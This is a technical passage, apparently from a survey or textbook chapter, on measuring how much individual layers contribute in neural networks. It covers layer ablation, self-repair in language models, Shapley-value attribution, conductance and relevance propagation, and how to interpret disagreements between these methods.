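Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) showed in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that the effect of deleting a layer depends heavily on whether the network has residual connections. They trained a 15-layer VGG network and a ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, then deleted one layer or block at a time. Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In the ResNet, deleting a block that lowers the image resolution had a modest effect, and deleting any other block made no noticeable difference.

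Veit and colleagues begin their explanation by expanding the residual sum. The signal can pass through each block or around it, so a network of $L$ blocks contains $2^L$ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes half of these paths, whereas deleting a VGG layer breaks the only path. When they deleted more blocks or shuffled the blocks, the error rose smoothly, as it does when models are removed from an ensemble.

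However, the number of paths is a poor measure of contribution. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks left $2^{44}$ paths, about a thousandth of the original number, yet the error was only around 20%. The paths also share blocks and weights, so they do not contribute independently.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, ran similar experiments on transformers, mainly the 32-layer Llama2-7B and BERT-Large. Skipping one of the first layers was catastrophic, but Llama2-7B was fairly robust to skipping a middle layer or exchanging it with its neighbour. The team then altered whole runs of middle layers without any retraining of Llama2. Listed from most to least damaging, the main variants were:

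- replacing every layer in the run with a copy of the centre layer
- skipping the run
- running all its layers in parallel on the same input and averaging the results
- running the layers in reverse order
- running them in random order.

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer harmed performance more than any other variant, which suggests that the middle layers do different things in a shared format. Both reordered versions did better than skipping the layers, so the layers still contributed something useful out of order. Changing the order harmed performance most on school mathematics problems and science questions, and less on tests of everyday common sense.

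*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) later separated two tests that researchers often treat as one. Replacement overwrites a block with a copy of another, and interchange swaps the two. Both tests use KL divergence to measure how far the model's output probabilities move. In the language model Qwen3-8B, the two tests led to different choices of layers to delete, and deleting those chosen by interchange did several times less damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of test made no difference to the damage. Deleting the one layer chosen by interchange from Qwen3-8B raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 2.5%, while deleting the layer chosen by CKA raised it by 9.6%.

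Layers that can be deleted with little damage are not necessarily wasted. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) trained small transformers that could bypass middle layers for easy tokens. For the same computation, these models predicted text no better than ordinary transformers with fewer layers.

### Total and direct effects

Skipping a block removes its own addition and may also change what later blocks add. The total effect includes both changes. The direct effect leaves out the second, which a researcher can do by holding the outputs of all later components at their original values:

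$$\mathrm{TE}_l = s - s(f_l \to \tilde f_l), \qquad \mathrm{DE}_l = s - s(f_l \to \tilde f_l,\ \text{later outputs held}).$$

With the final normalisation also fixed, the direct effect of skipping a block is its direct contribution.

McGrath and colleagues compared the total and direct effects of individual layers in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport a named player plays. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP sublayer at the last token with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer. In most layers and for most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a useful layer should also deprive later layers of something they need. This suggests that something later in the network was making up part of the loss.

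The early layers were an exception, with large total effects but almost no direct ones, because they act through later layers. The last layers had mostly direct effects because few components come after them.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two responses. First, when they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Second, several late MLP sublayers that normally lower the logit of the top answer lowered it by less. At middle layers, where the responses were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth, and after ablations at layer 23 the MLPs produced nearly all of the response.

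An earlier study of GPT-2 suggested that models learn such backups because dropout switches off parts of them during training. But Chinchilla 7B has such backups too and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

The total effect alone can't show whether a later component was cancelling the removed component's contribution or replaced it after removal. Suppose a component adds $x$ to a logit. If a later component subtracts whatever the first one adds, removing the first leaves the logit unchanged. The logit also stays the same if the later component normally adds nothing but adds $x$ when the first is removed. The total effect is zero in both cases, but the first component's contribution reached the output only in the second.

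Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) in several families of models to look for self-repair on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the direct effect minus the total effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits but removing it lowers the answer's logit by only 0.2, its self-repair is 0.3.

Part of the repair came from normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the final state, so normalisation amplifies what is left. If nothing else responds, the new logit is

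$$s' = \frac{\rho}{\rho'}\,(s - D),$$

where $D$ is the head's direct contribution and $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are the sizes of the state before and after. With a logit of 15, a direct contribution of 0.5 and a ratio of only 1.02, the new logit is 14.79. The head's removal costs 0.21 logits instead of 0.5, although no later component has done anything.

For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation and in all cases with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda consider the 30% figure rough, because the fraction varied so much that they had to cap it between 0 and 100%. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation during the experiment.

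They also found MLP neurons that perform what they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds $x$ to the correct logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP sublayer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt, and many others made small changes that largely cancelled out.

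Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Do the compensating components switch on?

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite answers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes backups that stay dormant until another component fails. It uses a well-studied task in which GPT-2 Small reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the correct name. Removing all three lowered the correct name's margin over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage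 as the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model by its activation, its gradient or the effect of ablating it alone. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.94 at separating known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

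In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensating components already respond to the signal in the intact model, and that ablation reveals this response rather than switching the components on. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with and without the signal, so it can't show whether a component switched on at some threshold or changed steadily as the signal weakened. The researchers therefore varied the strength of the signal.

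Their task was to judge whether a statement is true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it claimed. In four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. The researchers set the neuron to

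$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between those two values, where it carries no information about which statement is true.

At each dose they measured how much a later neuron or similar direction $r$ contributed to the margin of the correct verdict. To do so, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement under the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. The contribution followed a straight line:

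$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is its gain. A direction with a negative gain is called a counterweight because it opposes the core's signal, and one with a positive gain is called a relay because it passes the signal on. Removing the signal takes the dose from 1 to 0 and changes the contribution by $-\gamma_r$, so a counterweight's contribution rises. For example, one neuron in the last layer of Mistral 7B had a constant of −0.39 and a gain of −0.40. It lowered the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 without the core's signal, a difference of 0.40 that would look like repair to someone who only ablated the core.

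Of the 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The median error was within 9% of each direction's range. Gains were generally larger for directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output.

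The same formula can describe a dormant backup. Another Mistral neuron had a constant of 0.095 and a gain of −0.093, so it contributed almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 once the signal was gone. Someone who tested only those two states would conclude it had switched on. Gong and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with a steady response. In GPT-2 Small on the name task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the linear law, and all seven were counterweights.

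### What the dose account leaves open

A standard ablation also delivers a dose, but the data determine how large it is. Setting the core neuron to a value $v$ gives

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 3, so setting the activation to zero is a dose of −3 for the true statement and +3 for the false one. Zero ablation therefore makes both statements look more false than any normal input would, rather than removing the signal. The mean activation over a balanced set of statements is close to the midpoint, but for a pair with a small difference $\Delta$, even a slight mismatch between the mean and the pair's midpoint is a large dose.

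The linear law held for doses between −1 and 1, but below −1 the response of most directions levelled off. The count of 68 covers directions with a nonzero gain, regardless of how well the line fits, and for a few of them the line explained about a tenth of the variance or less. Ahmad and colleagues chose candidates whose output weights visibly favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components. All of the main evidence comes from a single kind of question with a one-word answer, and from neurons and similar directions rather than whole layers.

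Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, compared with the 30% reported by Rushing and Nanda. The two figures may not conflict, because deleting a component usually shortens the final state, whereas exchanging one activation for another need not. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their check does not extend to deletion.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the different sources of repair side by side. They used the name task again and removed the heads that retrieve the right name. If $D$ is the direct contribution removed, the harm that remains at the output is

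$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $R$ is the reduction in suppression by heads known to suppress the answer, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP sublayers, and $N$ is the change due to the final normalisation. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits, of which $R$ accounted for 0.32, $B$ for 0.51 and $N$ for 0.14. Some of $B$ may also come from weaker suppression, since it does not separate components that help the answer more from those that oppose it less.

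Repair depended strongly on model size. When a contribution of 0.5 logits was removed, the smallest Pythia model tested (410 million parameters) repaired 0.55, so its margin improved slightly. The largest (12 billion) repaired only about 0.12. The suppressing heads normally cancelled the equivalent of 25% of the final margin in the small model and 5% in the large one, so reducing their suppression could restore less in the large model. The large model still had active backups, and when Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive ones at their original outputs, the harm from a somewhat larger ablation rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits.

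### Reading a small ablation effect

If removing a layer barely changes the score, the layer may contribute little. But another layer may do the same job, later components may have stopped cancelling the layer's output, or normalisation may have amplified what was left. Measuring the layer's direct effect as well helps to distinguish these cases. If the direct and total effects are both small on every relevant kind of input, the layer is probably not important for that score. If the direct effect is large and the total effect small, the researcher can repeat the ablation while holding later components at their original outputs, one group at a time, to see which ones compensated.

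Whether a small effect from removing a layer understates its contribution depends on the cause. If a later component always cancels 70% of what the layer adds, only 30% reaches the output, and the total effect of removal is a fair measure of the layer's net influence. If a backup was contributing nothing and replaced the layer only after its removal, the layer was responsible for the whole contribution in the intact network. Varying the strength of the layer's output, as well as removing it, gives some evidence about which case applies. Removing the layer together with suspected backups gives more evidence, and one can extend this by averaging over many sets of removed layers.

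There is no standard way to correct a measured effect for the damage a network repairs. Dividing the effect by 0.3, on the assumption that networks repair 70% of the damage, would be wrong for Pythia 12B and for many individual heads and tokens. For an engineer who plans to delete the layer, the uncorrected total effect is the right measure, but only for that model with its other layers in place. The Pythia results suggest that a deletion that is harmless in a small model may be harmful in a larger one.

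### Interventions on the example network

For the three blocks of the example network, the losses of accuracy in percentage points are:

| Intervention | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the block or use its mean output | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Use its output on a randomly drawn input | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Skip the block, with a readout that uses only the third coordinate | 50 | 0 | 0 |

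Without block 1, the final state is $(0,0,0)$ and every answer is a random guess. Without block 2, it is $(a, 0, ab)$, and the remaining $a$ cancels the label in two of the four cases. Without block 3, $b$ remains, with the same result. Resampling gives the same losses in a different way. In half of the draws, block 2 subtracts the wrong value and the first coordinate becomes 2 or −2, which never happens in the intact network.

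Blocks 2 and 3 matter only because the readout adds all three coordinates. If the readout used only the third coordinate, the blocks' step lengths and distance reductions would stay the same, but skipping both blocks would not lower performance. With the original readout, skipping both lowers performance by 25 points, no more than skipping either one alone.

Swapping blocks 2 and 3 does not affect performance, because each clears its own coordinate regardless of order. Replacing block 3 with a copy of block 2 lowers performance by 25 points, because the copy clears the first coordinate again and leaves $b$ in place. Swapping blocks 1 and 2 lowers it by 50 points, because block 1 then multiplies $b$ by zero. The blocks have no weights to reset.

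The network has no self-repair, because skipping one block does not change what the others add. Adding a fourth block that subtracts half of the third coordinate would introduce self-repair. Block 1 would then add 1 to the final margin and block 4 would add −0.5, giving 0.5 in every case. Skipping block 1 would reduce the margin to 0, so its total effect would be 0.5 although its direct effect is 1. If block 1 wrote $\lambda ab$ instead of $ab$, block 4 would add $-0.5\lambda$ to the margin, which is the linear law with a constant of 0 and a gain of −0.5. Block 4 follows the same rule whether block 1 is present or not.

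## Sharing credit among layers that interact

Skipping blocks 1, 2 and 3 of the example network one at a time lowers accuracy by 50, 25 and 25 points. These losses add up to 100 points, although the intact network scores only 50 points above chance. Block 1 contributes 25 of those 50 points on its own, and the other 25 require all three blocks. Skipping any block removes those shared 25 points, so the sum counts them three times. When two layers can each compensate for the loss of the other, the sum instead undercounts their contribution, because removing either one alone doesn't lower accuracy.

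### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a network, let the layers be the players and let $v(S)$ be the score of a network that keeps only the layers in the set $S$. Start with no layers, add them one at a time in some order, and credit each layer with the change in the score when it joins. The Shapley value is a layer's average credit over all possible orders:

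$$\phi_l = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{l\}} \frac{|S|!\,(L-|S|-1)!}{L!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{l\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $L$ layers, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the layers in $S$ come before layer $l$.

In the example network, accuracy is 50% for every set that lacks block 1, 75% for block 1 alone or with one other block, and 100% for all three. The six orders give these credits, in percentage points:

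| Order of joining | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 33.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The averages add up to the 50-point gain over chance. Block 1 gets the 25 points it adds alone, and each of the three blocks gets a third of the joint 25 points.

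Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply the rule to the filters of image networks. They choose it because no other rule meets all of these conditions:

- The shares add up to the total gain, $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- A part that never changes the score gets zero.
- Two parts that have the same effect on every set of other parts get equal shares.
- If the score is the sum of two scores, each share is the sum of the two corresponding shares.

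The proof relies on the fact that any score is a sum of amounts, positive or negative, each of which appears only when every member of a particular group is present. Parts outside the group don't affect that amount, so they get none of it, and the members are interchangeable, so they must split it equally. Each part's Shapley value is the sum of its shares.

These conditions govern how to divide a score, but the shares also depend on which score is used. If the example network's score is the average margin instead of accuracy, each block changes it by a fixed amount whichever other blocks are present. The shares are then 1, 0 and 0, the same as the direct contributions and the single-block ablation effects. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) computes Shapley values for language-model layers that it shrinks rather than removes. It likewise notes that testing one layer at a time would be enough if compression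 errors were independent and simply added up.

### Exact values and shortcuts

An exact calculation requires the score of every subset of layers, and each extra layer doubles the number of subsets. In *TACTICL*, Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger (2026) did this calculation for TabPFNv2, a 12-layer transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, by running all 4,096 subsets on each of 47 datasets. The same calculation for a 32-layer model would require running about 4.3 billion subsets on each dataset.

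The usual alternative is to sample random orders. One order takes about one run of the network per layer, so 1,000 orders of 32 layers take about 32,000 runs. The estimates are correct on average, and they still add up to the total gain because the credits within each order add up to it.

Ghorbani and Zou needed further shortcuts for Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters. Once so few filters remain that performance falls below a threshold, they treat further contributions as zero. They also look only for the 100 most important filters. They keep a confidence interval for each filter's value and sample only the filters whose interval contains the current hundredth-highest value. In a smaller network, this adaptive sampling reduced the number of samples from about 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters, and the values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling. In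 Inception-v3, removing the top ten filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the method.

In *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) varied only the layers in a window around the layer of interest and kept all the others in place. With a window of five layers, the 32-layer LLaMA-7B needs 512 subsets. They used the resulting Shapley values to decide how many weights to delete from each layer. They concluded that the window size hardly matters, which was true for LLaMA-7B but not for the language model OPT-6.7B under the simplest of three deletion methods, where perplexity was 525 with a window of three layers, 308 with five and 662 with seven.

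### Cornerstone layers

*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) estimated Shapley values for the attention and MLP sublayers of three language models. The score was accuracy on six sets of questions that test reading comprehension, common sense and elementary science. In one of the models, Mixtral 8x7B, each MLP sublayer consists of eight alternative networks called experts, two of which process each token.

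They removed at most four sublayers at a time, and only runs of neighbours. For the 64 sublayers of Llama 3 8B, this leaves about 250 networks to test instead of $2^{64}$. They also removed single sublayers and recorded the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Share of the top three sublayers | Three sublayers' share if all were equal | Loss from removing one cornerstone | Loss from removing one other sublayer |
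|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | 4.7% | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 1.9% | 36.7 | 0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 4.7% | 23.5 | 1.3 |

Zhang and colleagues call the dominant sublayers cornerstone layers. In every model, these layers include both sublayers of the first block. The third cornerstone is the MLP of block 2 in Llama 3 8B and of block 4 in Llama 3 70B. Removing a single cornerstone usually reduced the Llama models to chance accuracy, while Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six tasks. The accuracy losses from removing each sublayer of Llama 3 8B on its own add up to about 185 points, far more than the 100 points a model could possibly lose, so its sublayers clearly interact.

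With these shortcuts, two of the four guarantees no longer hold. First, the estimates don't add up to the model's gain over chance. The percentages in the table add up to 100% only because Zhang and colleagues divide each estimate by the sum of the estimates. Second, interchangeable sublayers may get different shares, because the method tests each one only alongside its own neighbours. The other two guarantees still hold. A sublayer that never affects the score gets zero, and a sublayer's share for a sum of scores equals the sum of its shares for each score. The sliding window has the same two defects, since each layer's value comes from a different set of subsets.

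Zhang and colleagues accept that leaving out heavily damaged networks inflates the estimates, but they maintain that the ranking stays accurate. However, redundancy can distort the ranking. Suppose sublayers 20 and 40 back each other up and are jointly worth 40 points, while sublayer 30 alone is worth 10. No run of four neighbours contains both backups, so each is credited with zero and sublayer 30 ranks first. The full Shapley values are 20 for each backup and 10 for sublayer 30.

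Removing one sublayer is enough to show the collapse, so the evidence that cornerstones exist does not depend on these estimates. It is less clear what the collapse means. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cornerstones turn the token embeddings into a form that all later layers need. A layer with that role has a large Shapley value however simple its own calculation is. For example, suppose every other layer adds a fixed number of points, but only when layer 1 is present. Each gain is then split equally between layer 1 and the layer that adds it, so layer 1 is credited with half of the total.

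Early layers also do not always dominate. *DFAMS* (2025) calculated Shapley values for groups of neurons in Qwen2.5-7B and found that the values rose over roughly the first six layers, fell in the middle layers and rose again near the end.

### Different layers for different tasks

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* applies its method, multi-perturbation Shapley-value analysis, to all 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B. The method samples complete random orders, so the guarantees hold except for sampling error. The calculation used 1,000 orders and took nearly nine days on one GPU.

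The model had to do arithmetic with large numbers, identify the language of a sentence and name the capitals of countries. The experts in the earliest layers mattered for all three tasks. Arithmetic also relied heavily on the middle layers. Naming capitals depended most on the first and last layers and hardly at all on the middle ones. Language identification depended most on the first few layers and moderately on the middle ones.

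The second layer had by far the highest average, and nearly all of it came from one expert. Removing that expert lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the layer's seven other experts made no significant difference. The arithmetic values also held for GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values lowered accuracy there by 14%. Removing a single high-value expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the 40 with the highest values lowered it to zero.

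These profiles cover only the experts, because the attention sublayers stayed in place throughout. Arithmetic may depend on middle-layer attention as much as on middle-layer experts, or much less. The test sets were also small, with 30 pairs of numbers for each arithmetic operation.

### Conductance and relevance propagation

Gradient methods avoid running thousands of damaged networks. Integrated Gradients moves the input gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input and adds up how much each input feature changes the output along the way. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend it to hidden units and call the result conductance. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplify the formula for a unit $y$ to

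$$\mathrm{Cond}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the output and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far. Each small step multiplies the change in the unit by the output's sensitivity to it. A unit that has reached its maximum effect has a gradient of zero at the real input, but the integral includes the earlier part of the path, where the unit still mattered. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses the method on a transformer that ranks search results.

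Layer conductance is the list of these values for all units in one layer. By the chain rule, the values in any layer that carries the whole signal add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. In the example network, with $(0,0)$ as the baseline input and the margin as the output, the three coordinates of the starting state have conductances of ½, ½ and 0. After each of the three blocks, they are 0, 0 and 1. The values show that the answer is in the third coordinate from block 1 onward, but their total is 1 at every stage, so it cannot be used to rank the blocks.

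Even within a layer, conductance does not always match the effect of ablation. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that a layer's total conductance equals the effect of resetting all its units to their baseline activations, but that this equality fails for subsets of units. Ghorbani and Zou note that gradient methods mostly explain single predictions and need a score with usable gradients. Accuracy has no usable gradients because it changes in jumps.

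Layer-wise relevance propagation sounds as if it should rank layers, but the name refers to its procedure. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed it to find the pixels behind a classification. It treats the output $f(x)$ as an amount of relevance and passes it back one layer at a time. In its basic form, unit $i$ receives

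$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k,$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation, $w_{ik}$ is its weight to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $R_k$ is that unit's relevance. Each unit thus divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they sent it. Bach and colleagues require the total to stay the same throughout:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}.$$

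This conservation property gives every layer exactly the same total, whatever the layer computes.

Residual networks seem to offer a way around this, because relevance can pass back through a block or through the connection around it. One could credit each block with the part that passes through it. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) considers two ways of splitting relevance. One sends half each way, and the other divides it at each coordinate in proportion to the absolute values of the block's output and the incoming state.

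The proportional rule would credit the blocks of the example network with 1, 0 and 0, because only block 1 adds anything to the coordinate that holds the label. The equal split would send half of the label's relevance through block 3, which does not change that coordinate. Both rules conserve the total, so we cannot use conservation to decide which credit is right. Otsuki and colleagues chose the proportional rule after experiments with pixel maps, which do not test credit for blocks.

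### Objections to Shapley values for layers

A layer's share depends on what replaces it. When Koshil and colleagues skipped layers of TabPFNv2, losing the first layer did by far the most harm. When they instead replaced missing layers with small networks trained to imitate them, the first three layers seemed safe to lose on classification tasks, and the last layer became the most important to keep. The shares also varied so much between datasets that no single ranking of layers held for all of them. All ablations depend on the substitute, so this is not a particular weakness of the Shapley value. An engineer who plans to install substitutes should calculate the shares with those substitutes, as Koshil and colleagues did.

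The objection about broken networks is harder to answer. The Shapley formula gives the same total weight to every size of $S$, so in a 32-layer model, half the weight falls on networks that contain at most 15 of the other 31 layers. Sun and colleagues call such combinations meaningless, since a network with only its first and last layers skips all the processing in between. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem for input features, where the calculation tests a model on combinations of values unlike any in its training data, so the result partly reflects how the model handles impossible inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports that Shapley values can give zero to relevant features and credit to irrelevant ones, and attributes this partly to including sets that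 should not count.

A badly damaged network usually scores at chance with or without one more layer, so comparing the two scores adds almost nothing to any layer's share. This is why Ghorbani and Zou can cut their calculation short. The weighting still matters, because layers that work only in a nearly complete network lose credit in every order in which they join early. Leaving out the broken networks also has a drawback, as the example of distant backups shows. For an engineer who will remove two or three layers, the scores of networks with two or three layers missing are more useful than a share averaged over networks of all sizes.

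One could also average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, a proposal Kumar and colleagues discuss. If each layer feeds all the later ones, only the network's own order remains. For the example network, that order gives the three blocks credits of 25, 0 and 25, which are the gains in accuracy of the provisional readout. Using only this order avoids networks with gaps in the middle, but it gives blocks 2 and 3 unequal credit for equivalent work.

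The shares also depend on how the researcher divides the network into players. Kumar and colleagues show that counting a duplicate feature separately changes the shares of the other features, even though the model's predictions stay the same. The same problem arises with layers. If blocks 2 and 3 of the example network count as one player, the joint 25 points are split two ways instead of three. Block 1's share then rises from 33.3 to 37.5 points, and the merged player gets 12.5 instead of the 16.7 that the two blocks had between them. For the same reason, the values of a layer's experts may not add up to the value the layer would have as a single player.

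When there are few players, a researcher can avoid this by reporting the amounts before dividing them. In the example network, the amounts are 25 points for block 1 alone and 25 for the three blocks together. Merging blocks 2 and 3 changes neither.

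## Checking an attribution when the methods disagree

Six measurements of the example network divide the credit among its three blocks in five different ways. Only the probe and the direct contribution agree, and both assign all the credit to block 1.

| Measure | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe gain for the label (points of accuracy) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Readout gain (points of accuracy) | 25 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
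| Average direct contribution (margin) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance reduction (degrees) | 35.3 | 9.7 | 45.0 | 90 |
| Skip effect (points of accuracy) | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Shapley value (points of accuracy) | 33.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 50 |

Block 3 has the largest distance reduction but no probe gain. It deletes $b$, the only thing left in the state besides the label. This shortens the distance to the label but does not help a probe that already gave $b$ zero weight. $b$ does affect the network's own readout, so block 3 has a readout gain of 25 points.

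Block 2 does the same for $a$, but has no readout gain because $b$ can still cancel the label at that point. The readout gain assigns the later block the whole benefit of clearing both inputs. The skip effect counts this benefit in full for every block it depends on, while the Shapley value splits it among those blocks. The direct contribution misses the benefit because it averages changes in the margin whether or not they affect accuracy.

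These numbers are all correct. Someone looking for the block that computes the product should use the probe gain, and someone planning to delete a block should use the skip effect.

### What a disagreement suggests in a real model

Nobody knows a trained network's mechanism in advance, but a disagreement between methods narrows the possibilities. Three patterns of disagreement are common, and each has several explanations that a further test can tell apart.

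| Pattern | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A property is decodable, but ablation does nothing | An earlier layer wrote it | Compare probes just before and just after the layer |
| | Later layers do not use it for this score | Swap in the property's value from another input, and try a score that depends on it |
| | Another component makes up for the loss | Measure the direct effect, then ablate suspected backups as well |
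| A layer takes a large step, but has little effect | Later layers ignore or undo the change | Track how much of the layer's addition survives in later states |
| | One strong feature or a few inputs dominate the distance | Repeat without them, and with a second distance |
| A layer has a large effect, but no decoding gain | It clears away interference or changes the format | Compare the model's own readout before and after the layer |
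| | It computes something nobody probed for | Probe for other properties and at other token positions |
| | The substitute breaks the network | Use mean or resample ablation, and check unrelated tasks |

The example network can produce all three patterns. A probe recovers $a$ perfectly after block 1, yet setting the first coordinate to zero there changes no answers, because block 2 clears it anyway. If the readout uses only the third coordinate, blocks 2 and 3 take long steps but have no effect. With the original readout, they have an effect but no decoding gain for the label. The readout gain explains this for block 3, but explaining it for block 2 also requires skipping the two blocks together.

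### Where probes and interventions agreed, and where they did not

Tao and colleagues found that the methods agreed well in language models that learn a labelling task from examples in the prompt. Their probes suggested that the model first works out the answer and then, in later layers, converts it into the prompt's label words. To test this, they ran the model on one question with the labels "true" and "false", and on another with "cat" and "dog". They then copied the last token's state at one layer from the first run into the second. If that state holds an answer not yet tied to a word, an answer of "true" in the first run should come out as "cat" in the second.

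In Gemma-7B, copying at layers 18 to 20 produced the predicted word at least 70% of the time for nearly all sets of labels. Copying at earlier layers rarely did, and copying at later layers increasingly made the model say "true". This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, since many kinds of damage lower accuracy but few would produce one particular wrong word. The result shows that the answer is available in a general form at layers 18 to 20, but it doesn't show exactly where either process starts or ends.

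The results were more mixed for Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They studied models trained on both images and text, and asked whether such models use image-related structure to answer questions that contain no image. They took the average difference between text and image representations as a direction $v$ of length one, and removed it from the state after a chosen layer:

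$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component along $v$. The spatial task was following directions on a grid, and the control task was evaluating logical expressions, with 250 questions for each. Selectivity is the loss on the spatial task minus the loss on the control task.

In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction $v$ after layer 5 lowered accuracy on the spatial task by 27.6 points, from 42.0% to 14.4%, and raised accuracy on the control task by 5.6 points, giving a selectivity of 33.2 points. None of 101 random directions matched this effect. Removing $v$ after any of layers 0 to 4 lowered accuracy by at most 6 points. A probe given only the state's position along $v$ distinguished the two tasks perfectly at layer 5, so the two methods agreed on that layer.

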